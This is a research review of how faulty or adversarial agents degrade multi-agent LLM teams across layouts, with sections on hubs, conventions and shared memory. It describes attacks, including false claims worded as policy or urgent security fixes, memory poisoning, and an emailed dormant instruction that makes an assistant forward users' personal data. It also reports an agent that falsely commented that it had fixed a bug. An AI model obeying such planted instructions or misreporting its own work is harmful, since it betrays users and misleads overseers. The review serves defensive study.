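An agent that keeps working but gets things wrong is easier to study than an overloaded one, because researchers can create it on demand. In a typical experiment, they make one member of a small team produce faulty output without telling the others, then compare the team's results with those of the same team without the fault. An ordinary member is a worker or a peer, not an orchestrator.

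In most of these experiments, a faulty member harms the final result least in hierarchical teams and most in chains. But the hierarchical teams' advantage comes largely from other agents checking the faulty one's work. Studies that measure how far a falsehood spreads, instead of how good the final result is, rank the layouts differently.

### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six published systems, two for each of three structures. In the linear systems, agents pass work in one direction. In the flat systems, they discuss it back and forth. The hierarchical systems combine discussion with a higher-level agent that reviews the answers.

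The experimenters created faults in two ways. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it did its usual job but made subtle errors, or left the agent unchanged and corrupted its messages on their way to the others. By default, they corrupted every message, altering a fifth of its lines or sentences. The teams wrote code, solved 50 arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Each task gave a score from 0 to 100.

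Averaged over the tasks, both kinds of fault and two models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), the hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, the flat ones 10.5 and the linear ones 23.7. The paper's abstract gives these point losses as percentages, but the losses were about 9%, 17% and 39% of the teams' fault-free scores. Every structure still did better than a faulty agent working alone. GPT-3.5 alone fell from 48 points to 22 with rewritten instructions and to 32 with corrupted output, while no structure running on GPT-3.5 fell below 38.

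The results for individual systems are less consistent. The table gives the scores for writing code with GPT-3.5 when messages are corrupted. Code with a logic error runs but does the wrong thing, while a syntax error breaks the rules of the programming language.

| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | No fault | Errors of logic | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
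| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

MetaGPT, which is linear, and AgentVerse, which is hierarchical, each lost 23.2 points to logic errors. The flat systems lost slightly more on average than the linear ones. Self-collaboration lost less than one point to syntax errors because it runs its code through a compiler, which rejects bad syntax. AgentVerse lost 29 points to syntax errors, while MAD's score rose. Huang and colleagues found that an obvious error can lead other agents to demand a rewrite, which sometimes also fixes existing mistakes.

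The six systems differ in size, prompts and the role of the faulty agent, so the main comparison cannot isolate the effect of the layout. For three of the four tasks, it included only one linear system (MetaGPT) and one flat system (Camel, which has two agents). A smaller test came closer to isolating the effect by giving four GPT-3.5 agents the arithmetic problems in two layouts. The star scored 36 without a fault, and 30 and 28 with the two kinds of fault. The fully connected team, in which every agent talked to all the others, scored 28 without a fault, and 20 and 16 with them. Each of the 50 problems was worth two points, so the star solved three and four fewer problems with the faults, and the fully connected team solved four and six fewer. The direction agrees with the main result, but a difference of one or two problems is weak evidence.

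### What a supervisor can catch

Huang and colleagues think hierarchical teams have an advantage because the higher-level agent reads several answers from agents that did the same subtask. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them, so the judge can compare a faulty debater's answer with a sound one.

An orchestrator that gives each of its ten workers a different country is less able to catch errors, because it has no second version of the chapter on France to compare with the first. It can discard a wrong figure only if the figure contradicts something else, looks implausible or fails a check against the source. The result for hierarchical teams therefore does not necessarily apply to every team with an orchestrator.

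*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models the value of checking. Each of n workers makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and the team fails if at least one error reaches the final result. Without a check, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a supervisor catches each error with probability d, an error survives with probability p(1 − d), and the team fails with probability

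1 − (1 − p(1 − d))<sup>n</sup>

With ten workers and a 5% chance of error each, a supervisor that catches three errors out of four cuts the team's failure rate from 40% to 12%. In the model, a team of n workers without a supervisor fails at most n times as often as a single worker. Here that limit is ten times, and the actual figure is eight. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of teams, because if each worker writes one chapter, a single agent writing all ten would also have ten chances to make a mistake.

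The model assumes that errors are independent. If all the workers make the same mistake, comparing their answers reveals nothing.

In a chain, every later step builds on an early error, and a later agent that notices the error cannot report it to the agent that made it. In MetaGPT, for example, the faulty code engineer passes its work to a test engineer, who delivers the final result. One-way communication is therefore a large part of the problem, and adding a check can remove most of it without changing the rest of the layout.

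Huang and colleagues tested two changes to the linear Self-collaboration system. One told each agent that it could challenge the work it received, and the other added an inspector that read and corrected every message. When the coder was instructed to make errors, the system's score fell from 76.2 to 43.3. Permission to challenge raised the score to 70.7, the inspector raised it to 74.4, and both together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. However, an inspector that reads every message is a new hub, and the test did not include a faulty inspector.

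Checks also fail in predictable ways. In one case, an agent left a bug in its code but added a comment claiming to have fixed it, and the other agents accepted the code. This kind of comment could mislead all six systems. Subtle faults can do more harm than obvious ones. With a fifth of the messages corrupted, raising the share of wrong lines in them from 40% to 60% improved the scores of MetaGPT, Self-collaboration and MAD, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

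Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) summarises two other studies that support the importance of checking. MAST, a study of about 1,600 records of runs from seven agent frameworks, attributes 8.2% of failures to missing or incomplete checks and 9.1% to incorrect checks. Systems with an explicit verifier failed less often. In MAS-FIRE, researchers introduced 15 types of fault into three systems. Linear pipelines were extremely vulnerable, while designs in which agents repeatedly revise their work reached robustness scores of 79% to 91%.

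### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* gives each layout a single score for how much it amplifies errors. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and layout, up from 180 in the first. Teams and single agents had the same token budget.

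The largest contrast is between independent and centralised teams. In an independent team, workers never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator checks the outputs before combining them. Both teams are star-shaped, so the contrast comes closer to measuring the value of checking than of layout. However, the orchestrator also divides up the task and can return to its workers over several rounds, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

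| Team | Error amplification factor | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised (all agents debate) | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid (orchestrator and peer contact) | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The factor of 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agents failed 53% of their tasks, so a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The bound in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also rules out this reading, because the teams in the main analysis had at most four agents. *Biological Motifs* nevertheless quotes both factors next to its bound.

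The factor is what the study calls a trace-level measure. It uses the tokens in each run's records to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. The study also defines a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of the table applies that definition to the average success rates, and only the independent teams fall within the range. Independent teams' factual error rate was 4.6% worse than a single agent's, while that of teams with an orchestrator or a debate was 22.7% better on average.

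The 17.2 and 4.4 therefore support the claim that checking limits errors, but not any particular estimate of how often a team fails. The study applied one value per layout to all six benchmarks, and the factor had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.66) once the statistical model accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency. The study also recorded the mistakes that agents made by themselves instead of introducing faults, which is realistic but does not show what happens when one known member is unreliable.

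The breakdown by type of error is more informative about what an orchestrator catches.

| Type of error | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out facts established earlier | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself or its premises | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | 0% | 1.8% |

Centralised teams made far fewer omissions and contradictions, which an agent can spot by comparing several reports. Their advantage in numerical accuracy was smaller, probably because a slightly wrong figure looks much like a correct one. In hybrid teams, numerical errors rose to 26.4% and misunderstandings to 12.4%.

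### Why other studies rank the layouts differently

One early study suggests nearly the opposite ranking from Huang's. *NetSafe* (2024), by Yu, Wang and colleagues, studied attacks on networks of agents that exchange messages repeatedly, and found that networks were safer when their agents were farther from the attackers on average. In a team of ten with one faulty worker, the other nine are on average 1 step away in a mesh, 1.9 steps in a star and 3.7 steps in a chain. By this measure, the chain should be the safest.

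The two findings can both be true because they concern different kinds of harm. Distance slows the spread of a false claim from agent to agent. But in a chain, the last agent gives the team's answer and receives information about the earlier steps only through the agents before it, so a fault can spread slowly and still ruin the result.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also measured how false claims spread in teams with adversarial agents. The claims spread least in a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, more in a fully connected team, and most in a scale-free network, where hubs passed unsupported claims to much of the network. Xie and colleagues fitted their spreading model to observed errors and estimated an adoption probability of 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a mesh.

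By contrast, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, found that the chain and the cycle, or ring, were the most affected layouts. Their agents used a person's record to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital. For each task, the researchers ran 1,000 cases twice, once normally and once after replacing an agent's answer with a biased one, and counted how many later decisions changed. Fully connected teams and a mesh, which the paper treats as a separate layout, changed least. In the star, a faulty centre did more harm than a faulty outer agent.

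The findings on rings probably disagree because the agents received different amounts of sound information. In Chataigner's experiment, every agent had the person's full record and could form its own opinion. In a fully connected team of ten, a biased answer is one of nine that an agent reads, but in a chain it may be the only one. This resembles the threshold model, in which sound neighbours protect an agent. Where agents cannot check a claim, each additional link is more like another chance of infection, as in the simple contagion model. Team size matters for the same reason. In a fully connected team of four, one faulty member supplies a third of what each of the others reads.

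How widely a false claim spreads is also a poor guide to the damage it does. In *Colosseum* (2026), several adversaries repeated one false claim about a single victim, for example that it was unavailable for meetings all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries in most layouts, but the team's overall success at scheduling meetings suffered less. When each adversary lied about a different victim, the claims spread less but harmed the schedule more. Chataigner and colleagues similarly found that many changes in single agents' decisions disappeared when the team combined its answers.

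| Study | Fault | Measure | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One agent's faulty work | Quality of the final result | Hierarchical | Linear |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Replaced answers | Later decisions that changed | Fully connected, mesh | Chain, cycle |
| *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* | False claims from adversaries | Spread between agents | Ring | Scale-free |

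The ranking also depends on the task. In Huang's experiments, a fault lowered scores by 22.6 points in writing code, 9.9 in arithmetic and about 5 in each of the other two tasks, where small errors matter less. The scaling study found large differences between tasks even without deliberate faults. Centralised teams did best in financial analysis, where they beat a single agent by 81%. Debating teams did best in web research and office tasks. In a planning game set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and centralised teams did 50% worse. Choosing a hierarchy only for its fault tolerance could therefore lose more performance when every member works properly than it saves when one is faulty.

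Some studies find little difference between layouts. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) planted misinformation in chains, fully connected teams and teams whose planning agent chose the links, and found significant harm in all three. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of 300 attack scenarios and 100 harmless ones, found teams with three patterns of interaction highly susceptible to attack. *ACIArena* (2026) is a similar benchmark for attacks that pass from agent to agent. Both benchmarks use deliberate attacks, which are a harsher test than one faulty member's ordinary mistakes.

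### Older and newer models

Most of the evidence for the hierarchical advantage comes from models that are now old. Besides GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B and, on arithmetic alone, OpenAI's o1-mini. With Llama, hierarchical teams lost 9 points when one agent had faulty instructions and 21 when its messages were corrupt. Flat teams lost 38 and 40 points, and linear teams lost 62 and 35. Hierarchical teams lost the least in both tests, but the order of the flat and linear teams reversed. With o1-mini, hierarchical teams lost 18 and 4 points, while linear teams lost up to 64.

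The scaling study used models from 2025, the most capable being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tried newer ones on only one benchmark. Chataigner's agents ran on Qwen and Gemma models. Some of these models moved towards the planted bias, while others moved away from it or changed their decisions in no consistent direction. None of these studies repeats Huang's comparison on the leading models of 2026.

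The closest substitute is *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), which gave teams of web-browsing agents harmful requests to carry out. The fault therefore came from the user's request and not from a member of the team. The paper separates requests that a team refused while planning, stopped during the work or completed. With Qwen3-VL, a star completed 37% of the harmful tasks, against 20–21% for the chain and the mesh. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the mesh was the worst at 36%, and the other layouts ranged from 26% to 35%. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% in any layout. The riskiest layout can therefore differ from model to model.

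A stronger model doesn't always make a team more tolerant of faults either. In one of the MAS-FIRE tests that Meiklejohn describes, the experimenters told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. Teams running on GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while those on DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones.

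## How much more damage does a faulty hub do?

A few experiments have placed the same fault first in a worker and then in the team's central agent. In each, the fault did three to ten times as much damage in the central agent.

### A false claim in a team of four

Xie and colleagues ran this comparison in LangGraph and CrewAI, using a star of one manager and three workers in each. They wrote a false claim into one agent's standing instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then traced the claim through the team's messages and measured how many agents adopted it.

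| Framework | Adoption when the claim starts at the manager | Adoption when it starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |

Adoption again meant repeating the notice or relying on it without rejecting it. Each agent's adoption was recorded at each step only as yes or no, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge could miss an agent that partly accepts a false premise, for example by quietly relaxing a requirement.

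Both figures for workers are below 25%. In a team of four, a worker that accepted the notice and told nobody would already produce a rate of 25%, so either the count leaves out the worker that received the notice, or that worker often ignored its own instructions. In both cases, very little got past the manager.

If an accident is equally likely to strike any of the four agents, the published rates average 32% in LangGraph and 37% in CrewAI. An attacker who targets the manager gets 100%, about three times as much. Most of the accidental damage also comes from the manager. In LangGraph, the one accident in four that hits the manager accounts for about three quarters of the average.

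The contagion model from earlier sections predicts a smaller gap. It makes a fault's early growth depend on the starting agent's weight in the leading eigenvector of the link matrix. In a star of n agents, the centre's weight is √(n − 1) times a worker's, or 1.7 times for four agents, and the gap shrinks further as the fault spreads. The measured ratios of 6 and 10 are far larger. A likely reason is that the model gives every link the same adoption probability. Workers receive a manager's message as an instruction, while the manager receives a worker's message as a report to assess, so a false claim probably travels down much more easily than up.

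### Two stars with different success rates

The same layout can still behave very differently in different software. In another test, Xie and colleagues acted as an outside attacker who could not change any agent's standing instructions and could only insert a single message into the team's conversation. They counted an attack as successful if the team's final product contained the false claim. The tasks were data analysis, multi-step calculation and general-knowledge questions, and they ran each combination of framework, task type and wording 60 times.

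| Wording of the message | CrewAI, attacks that succeeded | LangGraph, attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The bare false claim | at most 3% | at most 12% |
| Presented as company policy or as already verified | 32–52% | 100% |
| Presented as an urgent security fix | 33–47% | 98–100% |

Both frameworks mostly ignored the bare claim. When the attacker made the claim look more credible, LangGraph failed almost every time and CrewAI between a third and half of the time. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to how each framework routes and reuses messages. Consistent with this, the LangGraph supervisor adds every worker's result to a shared record of the task, while the CrewAI manager collects the workers' outputs before issuing new instructions, and its workers do not read one another's raw messages. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not change one feature at a time.

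The manager's position therefore does not determine how much damage occurs. In CrewAI, a notice in the manager's instructions always reached every agent, but a well-worded message from outside failed at least half the time on most tasks. Two star frameworks are too few to tell which is typical.

### Why a stubborn agent does more at the centre

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, repeated the comparison in networks of six agents, using models from six families. One agent had instructions to argue persuasively for a wrong answer and never give way. It could not rewrite the other agents' instructions or change the links between agents, and it did not know the network's layout. An attack succeeded if the group settled on the attacker's answer.

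They explain the results with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group influence one another's opinions. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted mix of the belief it started with, its current opinion, and the opinions of the agents it listens to. When opinions stop changing, each agent's opinion b<sub>i</sub> satisfies

b<sub>i</sub> = g s<sub>i</sub> + (1 − g) Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> b<sub>j</sub>

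Here s<sub>i</sub> is the agent's initial belief, w<sub>ij</sub> is the share of its attention it gives to agent j, and g, between 0 and 1, measures how firmly it holds to its initial belief.

Suppose five honest agents start with an opinion of 0, have a g of 0.3 and give equal weight to every agent they are linked to, while the attacker always holds an opinion of 1. The table compares the honest agents' average final opinion with the success rates Abedini and colleagues measured.

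| Position of the attacker | Measured success rate | Average honest opinion in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Any agent in a fully connected network | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Worker in a star | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The two columns measure different things, and the value of g is only an illustration, so the closeness of the numbers means little. The ranking, however, follows from the equation. Each worker in a star listens only to the centre, so only the worker's own initial belief dilutes a faulty centre's influence. In the fully connected network, the attacker is one voice in five. A faulty worker in a star is also one voice in five, but only to the centre, and its influence reaches the other workers only through the centre.

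The attacker's position matters in this model only because honest agents hold on to their initial beliefs. If g is 0, they give those beliefs no weight, and a single attacker who never gives way eventually wins over the whole group from any position. Abedini and colleagues accordingly find that agreeable agents are especially vulnerable, and that adding honest agents or making them more stubborn helps the group resist. However, stubbornness also makes it harder for the group to agree.

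The measured rates for a team of six also show the contrast between random failure and targeted attack that Albert and colleagues found in networks of 10,000 nodes. If the attacker controls a random agent, the attack's success rate in the star averages (0.65 + 5 × 0.24)/6, or 0.31, about the same as the 0.33 in the fully connected network. If the attacker can choose the agent, the star's rate more than doubles to 0.65, while the fully connected network's stays at 0.33 because all its positions are alike.

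### Committed agents in a population of 10,000

A team of four or six agents has only one hub. For networks with many hubs, the best evidence comes from Passaro and colleagues, who asked how many agents it takes to overturn a convention that a whole population has already adopted. Their agents played the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. Two linked agents each produce one of two words without knowing the other's choice, and both score points if the words match. There is no reward for agreement across the whole population, but it usually ends up using one word.

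Running a language model for every move would take too much computation with 10,000 agents. The simulation instead used tables that several of the same researchers had earlier extracted from four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4). An agent remembers at most its last five meetings, so its memory has 1,365 possible states. For each state, the table gives the probability that the model would choose each word. Simulations with these tables closely matched simulations that queried the models directly.

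Each robustness test began with all 10,000 agents agreeing on one word. The researchers then replaced some of them with committed agents, which always produce the other word. The critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that switched the whole population in at least half of 200 runs. The researchers repeated the test for eleven pairs of words, such as "old" and "young", in both directions and with all four models.

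The agents were connected in networks with power-law degrees, and each had between 4 and 100 links. With an exponent of 2.5, the links were unevenly distributed, and the best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 each, against a mean of 8.64. With an exponent of 5, most agents had 4 or 5 links and the mean was 4.76.

| Network | Committed agents placed | Median critical mass | Mean critical mass |
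|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | On the hubs | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| Uneven | At random | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Uneven | On the least connected agents | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| Near-even | On the hubs | 6.4% | 14.5% |
| Near-even | At random | 12.8% | 19.0% |
| Near-even | On the least connected agents | 15.4% | 21.3% |

In the uneven network, the median number of agents an attacker needs to control is about a sixth as large when those agents are hubs as when they are chosen at random. The mean is a little under half as large, because a few conventions are very hard to overturn from any position. Hubs were never worse for the attacker than random agents in any combination of model, word pair and direction.

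The network with the larger hubs was harder to overturn from random positions and easier to overturn from its hubs. This is again the pattern of tolerance to accidents and weakness to attack, but the comparison is confounded because that network also has almost twice as many links.

The word that committed agents promoted could matter more than their positions in the network. For three word pairs, a population running on QwQ-32B gave up one of the words only when committed agents held about 98% of all positions, even if they took the hubs first. For two of those pairs, a handful of committed agents at the hubs was enough to cause the opposite switch. With Llama, some populations abandoned a word without any committed agents. In these cases, the model's preference for one word decides the outcome, and the network only changes how many committed agents a switch requires.

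### Counting link ends instead of agents

The critical mass on the uneven network ranges from 2.6% to 35% of agents, depending on which agents are committed, but the committed agents hold a similar number of link ends in each case. A network of 10,000 agents with a mean degree of 8.64 has 86,400 link ends. At the median critical mass, 260 committed hubs with an average of about 54 links hold about 14,000 of these, 1,600 randomly chosen agents hold about 13,800, and the 3,490 least connected agents, with 4 or 5 links each, hold between 14,000 and 15,200.

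| Network | Committed agents placed | Agents needed | Links per committed agent | Share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | On the hubs | 260 | about 54 | 16% |
| Uneven | At random | 1,600 | 8.6 | 16% |
| Uneven | On the least connected agents | 3,490 | 4.0–4.4 | 16–18% |
| Near-even | On the hubs | 640 | about 9 | 13% |
| Near-even | At random | 1,280 | 4.8 | 13% |
| Near-even | On the least connected agents | 1,540 | 4.0 | 13% |

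Passaro and colleagues did not calculate these shares. The calculation combines their median critical masses with the degrees they report. For the hubs of the near-even network, it also assumes that the degrees follow the stated power law exactly. The results suggest that whether an attack succeeds depends on the share of interactions the attacker controls, regardless of how many agents that takes.

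Their equations support the same conclusion. In the simulation, each meeting is between the two agents joined by a randomly drawn link, so an agent with 54 links takes part in 13.5 times as many meetings as an agent with 4. If the links are constantly reshuffled, an agent's chance of being any ordinary agent's next partner is proportional to its degree. The share of every ordinary agent's meetings that are with committed agents then equals the committed agents' share of all link ends, whether those ends belong to a few hubs or to thousands of agents with few links.

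The rule is only approximate. Each pooled median covers 88 combinations of model, word pair and direction, and the median combination may differ between placements. For the pair "husband" and "wife" on QwQ-32B, in the direction that is easier to overturn, the critical masses on the uneven network are 7% for hubs, 22% for random agents and 39% for the least connected. By a similar calculation, these groups hold about 29%, 22% and 19% of link ends. Taking the hubs still required far fewer agents, but more links.

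The share of link ends does not explain the differences between networks either. According to the equations for reshuffled links, the critical share should be the same on every network, including one where everyone can meet everyone. With Phi-4, random committed agents had to make up 28.8% of a fully connected population to overturn its preferred word, but only 12.8% when every agent had four fixed partners. Fixed partners made the population easier to overturn for most models, but with Llama the critical share rose from 23.7% to 30.7%. Fixed partners may lower the threshold because an agent that happens to have two committed partners out of four meets them repeatedly.

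The advantage of hubs also depends on who starts the conversations. Under the paper's other rule, a random agent starts each meeting and picks one of its neighbours. A hub still receives many approaches but starts no more meetings than anyone else, so the best-connected 2.5% of agents would fill about 9% of the places in all meetings instead of 16%. Anyone looking for the hubs of a real system should therefore count messages as well as links.

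An orchestrator is an extreme case of the same principle. In a star network, the centre holds half of all link ends, however many workers there are, and is every worker's only partner. In the simulations, a far smaller share, 16%, was enough to overturn a typical convention. That figure does not apply directly to workers with their own task and sources, because they have more to go on than the words their last five partners used.

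The naming game is also very simple. The agents do not know whom they are meeting and cannot argue. Their responses come from a table fixed in advance, so they cannot learn to distrust a partner that never changes its mind. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. The ranking of the positions is solid within this game, but the percentages are weak evidence about teams of current agents that exchange reasons and documents.

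### Overturning a convention in steps

The critical masses may also be higher than an attacker needs, because an attacker does not have to move a population directly to the target convention. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass for every pair among eight conventions, in populations of agents running on one of four open models. With a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% moved a population from one particular convention to another, but moving it back took more than 63%.

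Such differences can make a detour easier than a direct attack. Moving from A to B may take a majority of agents, while moving from A to C and then from C to B may take only a small minority each time. An attacker who controls one group of agents and can change their instructions between stages needs only enough agents for the harder stage. If a separate group carries out each stage, the attacker needs enough agents for both stages combined. Some detours reached conventions that no direct attack could establish.

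Fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate convention had a lower total cost than the direct route, and the share was even smaller for longer routes. The routes that beat the direct one tended to go through the same few conventions, which were easy to reach and easy to leave. An attacker who knows these conventions has an advantage, and a defender could watch for them.

Timing can also help an attack. In one Qwen population choosing among three conventions, 14% of the agents briefly promoted an intermediate convention and then switched to their real target. They succeeded, although a direct attack needed 17%. If they had switched too late, the population would have settled on the intermediate convention, which could then be harder to dislodge.

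Flint and colleagues studied only fully connected populations, in which no agent is a hub, while Passaro and colleagues allowed only two words, which rules out detours. An attacker who combined the two methods might need fewer agents than either study suggests, but neither experiment tests this. Both studies also treat the competing conventions as equally good. Agents might be less willing to give up a convention that helped them do their work.

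### A filter for workers' errors and a loudspeaker for its own

Huang and colleagues found that supervised teams cope best with one faulty worker, which is compatible with the centre being vulnerable. A worker's error has to pass the supervisor before it reaches anyone else, and a supervisor with several answers to compare can reject the odd one out. The supervisor's own error goes straight to every worker and into the final product, without another agent checking it first.

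In further tests, Huang and colleagues found that a star network with a sound leader still limited the errors of its other members. But a faulty planner, the agent that lays out the work for the others, did more damage than any other faulty member.

The figures of Xie and colleagues fit this account. A claim that started at a worker reached few agents in either star, while one that started at the manager reached them all. But a claim planted in the first agent to act also reached every agent in both fully connected frameworks and in one of the two chains, and 89% of agents in the other chain. So the star was unusual mainly in how little damage a worker could do. In the results of Abedini and colleagues, however, an attacker at the centre of a star succeeded twice as often as one in a fully connected network. The task may explain the difference, since their agents had opinions of their own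 to defend, whereas Xie's had little reason to doubt the claim.

A star's protection against faulty workers is also incomplete. *BlindGuard* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting compromised agents, describes how a worker that the detector misses can easily push misleading content to the centre of a star, which then distributes it to the entire team. In other layouts, the same content has to travel from agent to agent. Whether a worker's fault spreads through a star therefore depends on the judgement of the supervisor at the centre.

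That judgement is hard to observe from the outside. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) points out that in a hierarchy the senior agent's output replaces everyone else's work. A senior agent can play its role fluently, follow the procedure and even reach the correct decision without exercising any judgement. To detect this, the researchers put a model in the senior role and give it subordinates' work that they wrote in advance. They change one property of that work, hold everything else constant and check whether the senior agent's decision changes in response. A team's ordinary success rate would not reveal the problem, because a supervisor that approves everything looks competent as long as its workers are right.

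In the earlier example, a supervisor's checks cut the failure rate of a team of ten workers to 12%. If the supervisor also makes its own error in 5% of tasks, as often as each worker does, and nobody checks it, the team fails in about 16% of tasks. If the supervisor catches 95% of the workers' errors, the team's failure rate falls to about 7%, and the supervisor's own errors account for two thirds of that. Better checking of the workers cannot bring the team's failure rate below the supervisor's own 5%.

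## Do shared memory, document stores and tool servers act as hubs?

A supervisor can catch only the faults that pass through it. Agents that share a memory, document store or tool server can also pass faults to one another through that shared resource, and those faults may never reach the supervisor.

### Ten workers and one memory

Suppose ten agents never message each other, but each saves its findings in one shared memory and searches that memory before starting a new task. A map of their messages would show ten isolated agents.

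Two other maps are more useful. One counts the memory as a node, so the network is a star with ten links, one to each worker. Any two workers are two steps apart, because one writes an entry and the other reads it. This map predicts that if the memory crashes, no worker can learn anything from another. The other map shows only the workers, with a link between any two that can affect each other, so the network is a mesh with 45 links. It predicts that if one worker saves a false figure, all nine others can pick it up, with no agent in between to reject it.

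A shared memory therefore has the weaknesses of both a star network, which fails when it loses its centre, and a mesh, where faults can spread from agent to agent. An orchestrator at least reads its workers' reports before passing them on, but an ordinary store keeps whatever it receives.

How far an entry travels depends on how agents read the store. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence against poisoned memories, describes the usual method. Software converts the agent's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the few stored entries with the most similar lists and adds them to the model's context. An entry's links to agents therefore depend on what they ask. An entry about French retail sales will reach agents that ask about France or about retail, but probably not one that asks about Japanese steel.

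Some stores have no such filter. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that every participant in a group chat built with AutoGen sees the whole message history, so one poisoned contribution affects all later agents equally. It adds that developers who put several agents on one store often neglect to separate the agents' entries, for convenience. The paper lists threats but does not measure how common they are.

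### A fault that outlives its author

When agents only exchange messages, a false claim survives as long as some agent still holds it. The claim died out in the earlier chain of ten agents, where the adoption probability was 0.2 and the correction rate was 0.5.

Now suppose that one agent saves the claim to a memory that all ten read in every round. An operator can shut down the author, and every other agent can drop the claim, but the entry exposes them all again in the next round. Consider one agent that reads only the memory. In each round it adopts the claim with probability β if it does not hold it, and drops it with probability δ if it does. The two flows balance when the share of time s that it holds the claim satisfies β(1 − s) = δs, so

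s = β / (β + δ)

With the numbers above, that is 0.2/0.7, or 29%. If the agents also pass the claim along the chain, the average rises to about 38%, whereas without the memory it would be zero.

This formula has no threshold. Halving the adoption probability lowers the share to 17%, but the claim disappears only if the adoption probability is zero or the entry is deleted. A faulty entry behaves like a committed agent linked to every reader. If a store returned the entry in only 30% of searches, 97% of the agents that searched ten times would see it at least once.

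Deleting a poisoned entry may not be enough, because agents write down what they have read. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned memory, tested five memory systems and found in all five that the poison had spread beyond the entries first altered. Agents usually retrieved these traces together with the original entry, and less often without it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same loop in discussions among agents. Each message becomes part of what the next agent reads, so toxic language can persist in the transcript and in the models' habit of matching the tone around them. It can also persist in the compressed summary of the transcript, even after an operator deletes the original message.

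### Poisoned memories

Early attacks assumed that the attacker could directly alter an agent's memory or document collection, as AgentPoison did in 2024. MINJA, a later attack, needed only ordinary questions to an agent that several users shared. *SMSR* reports that attackers using MINJA got entries into the memory about 98% of the time with GPT-4 and Claude models, but this figure doesn't measure harm to later users.

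*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) assumed an attacker with less access, who could only send an email to a person whose AI assistant reads the inbox and keeps a long-term memory. The assistant stored an instruction from the email without the user noticing. The instruction stayed dormant until the user mentioned finance, health, law, tax or identity, and then led the assistant to forward the user's message to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker received all the personal data in that message.

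With no defence in place and 100 harmless sessions between the email and the trigger, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% with GPT-5-mini. These rates are upper bounds because the attacker knew the assistant's instructions, tools and type of memory, and an automated search refined each email over as many as 40 rounds. Four defences cut success to between 0% and 5% in most settings, but how much they reduced the assistant's usefulness varied widely by task.

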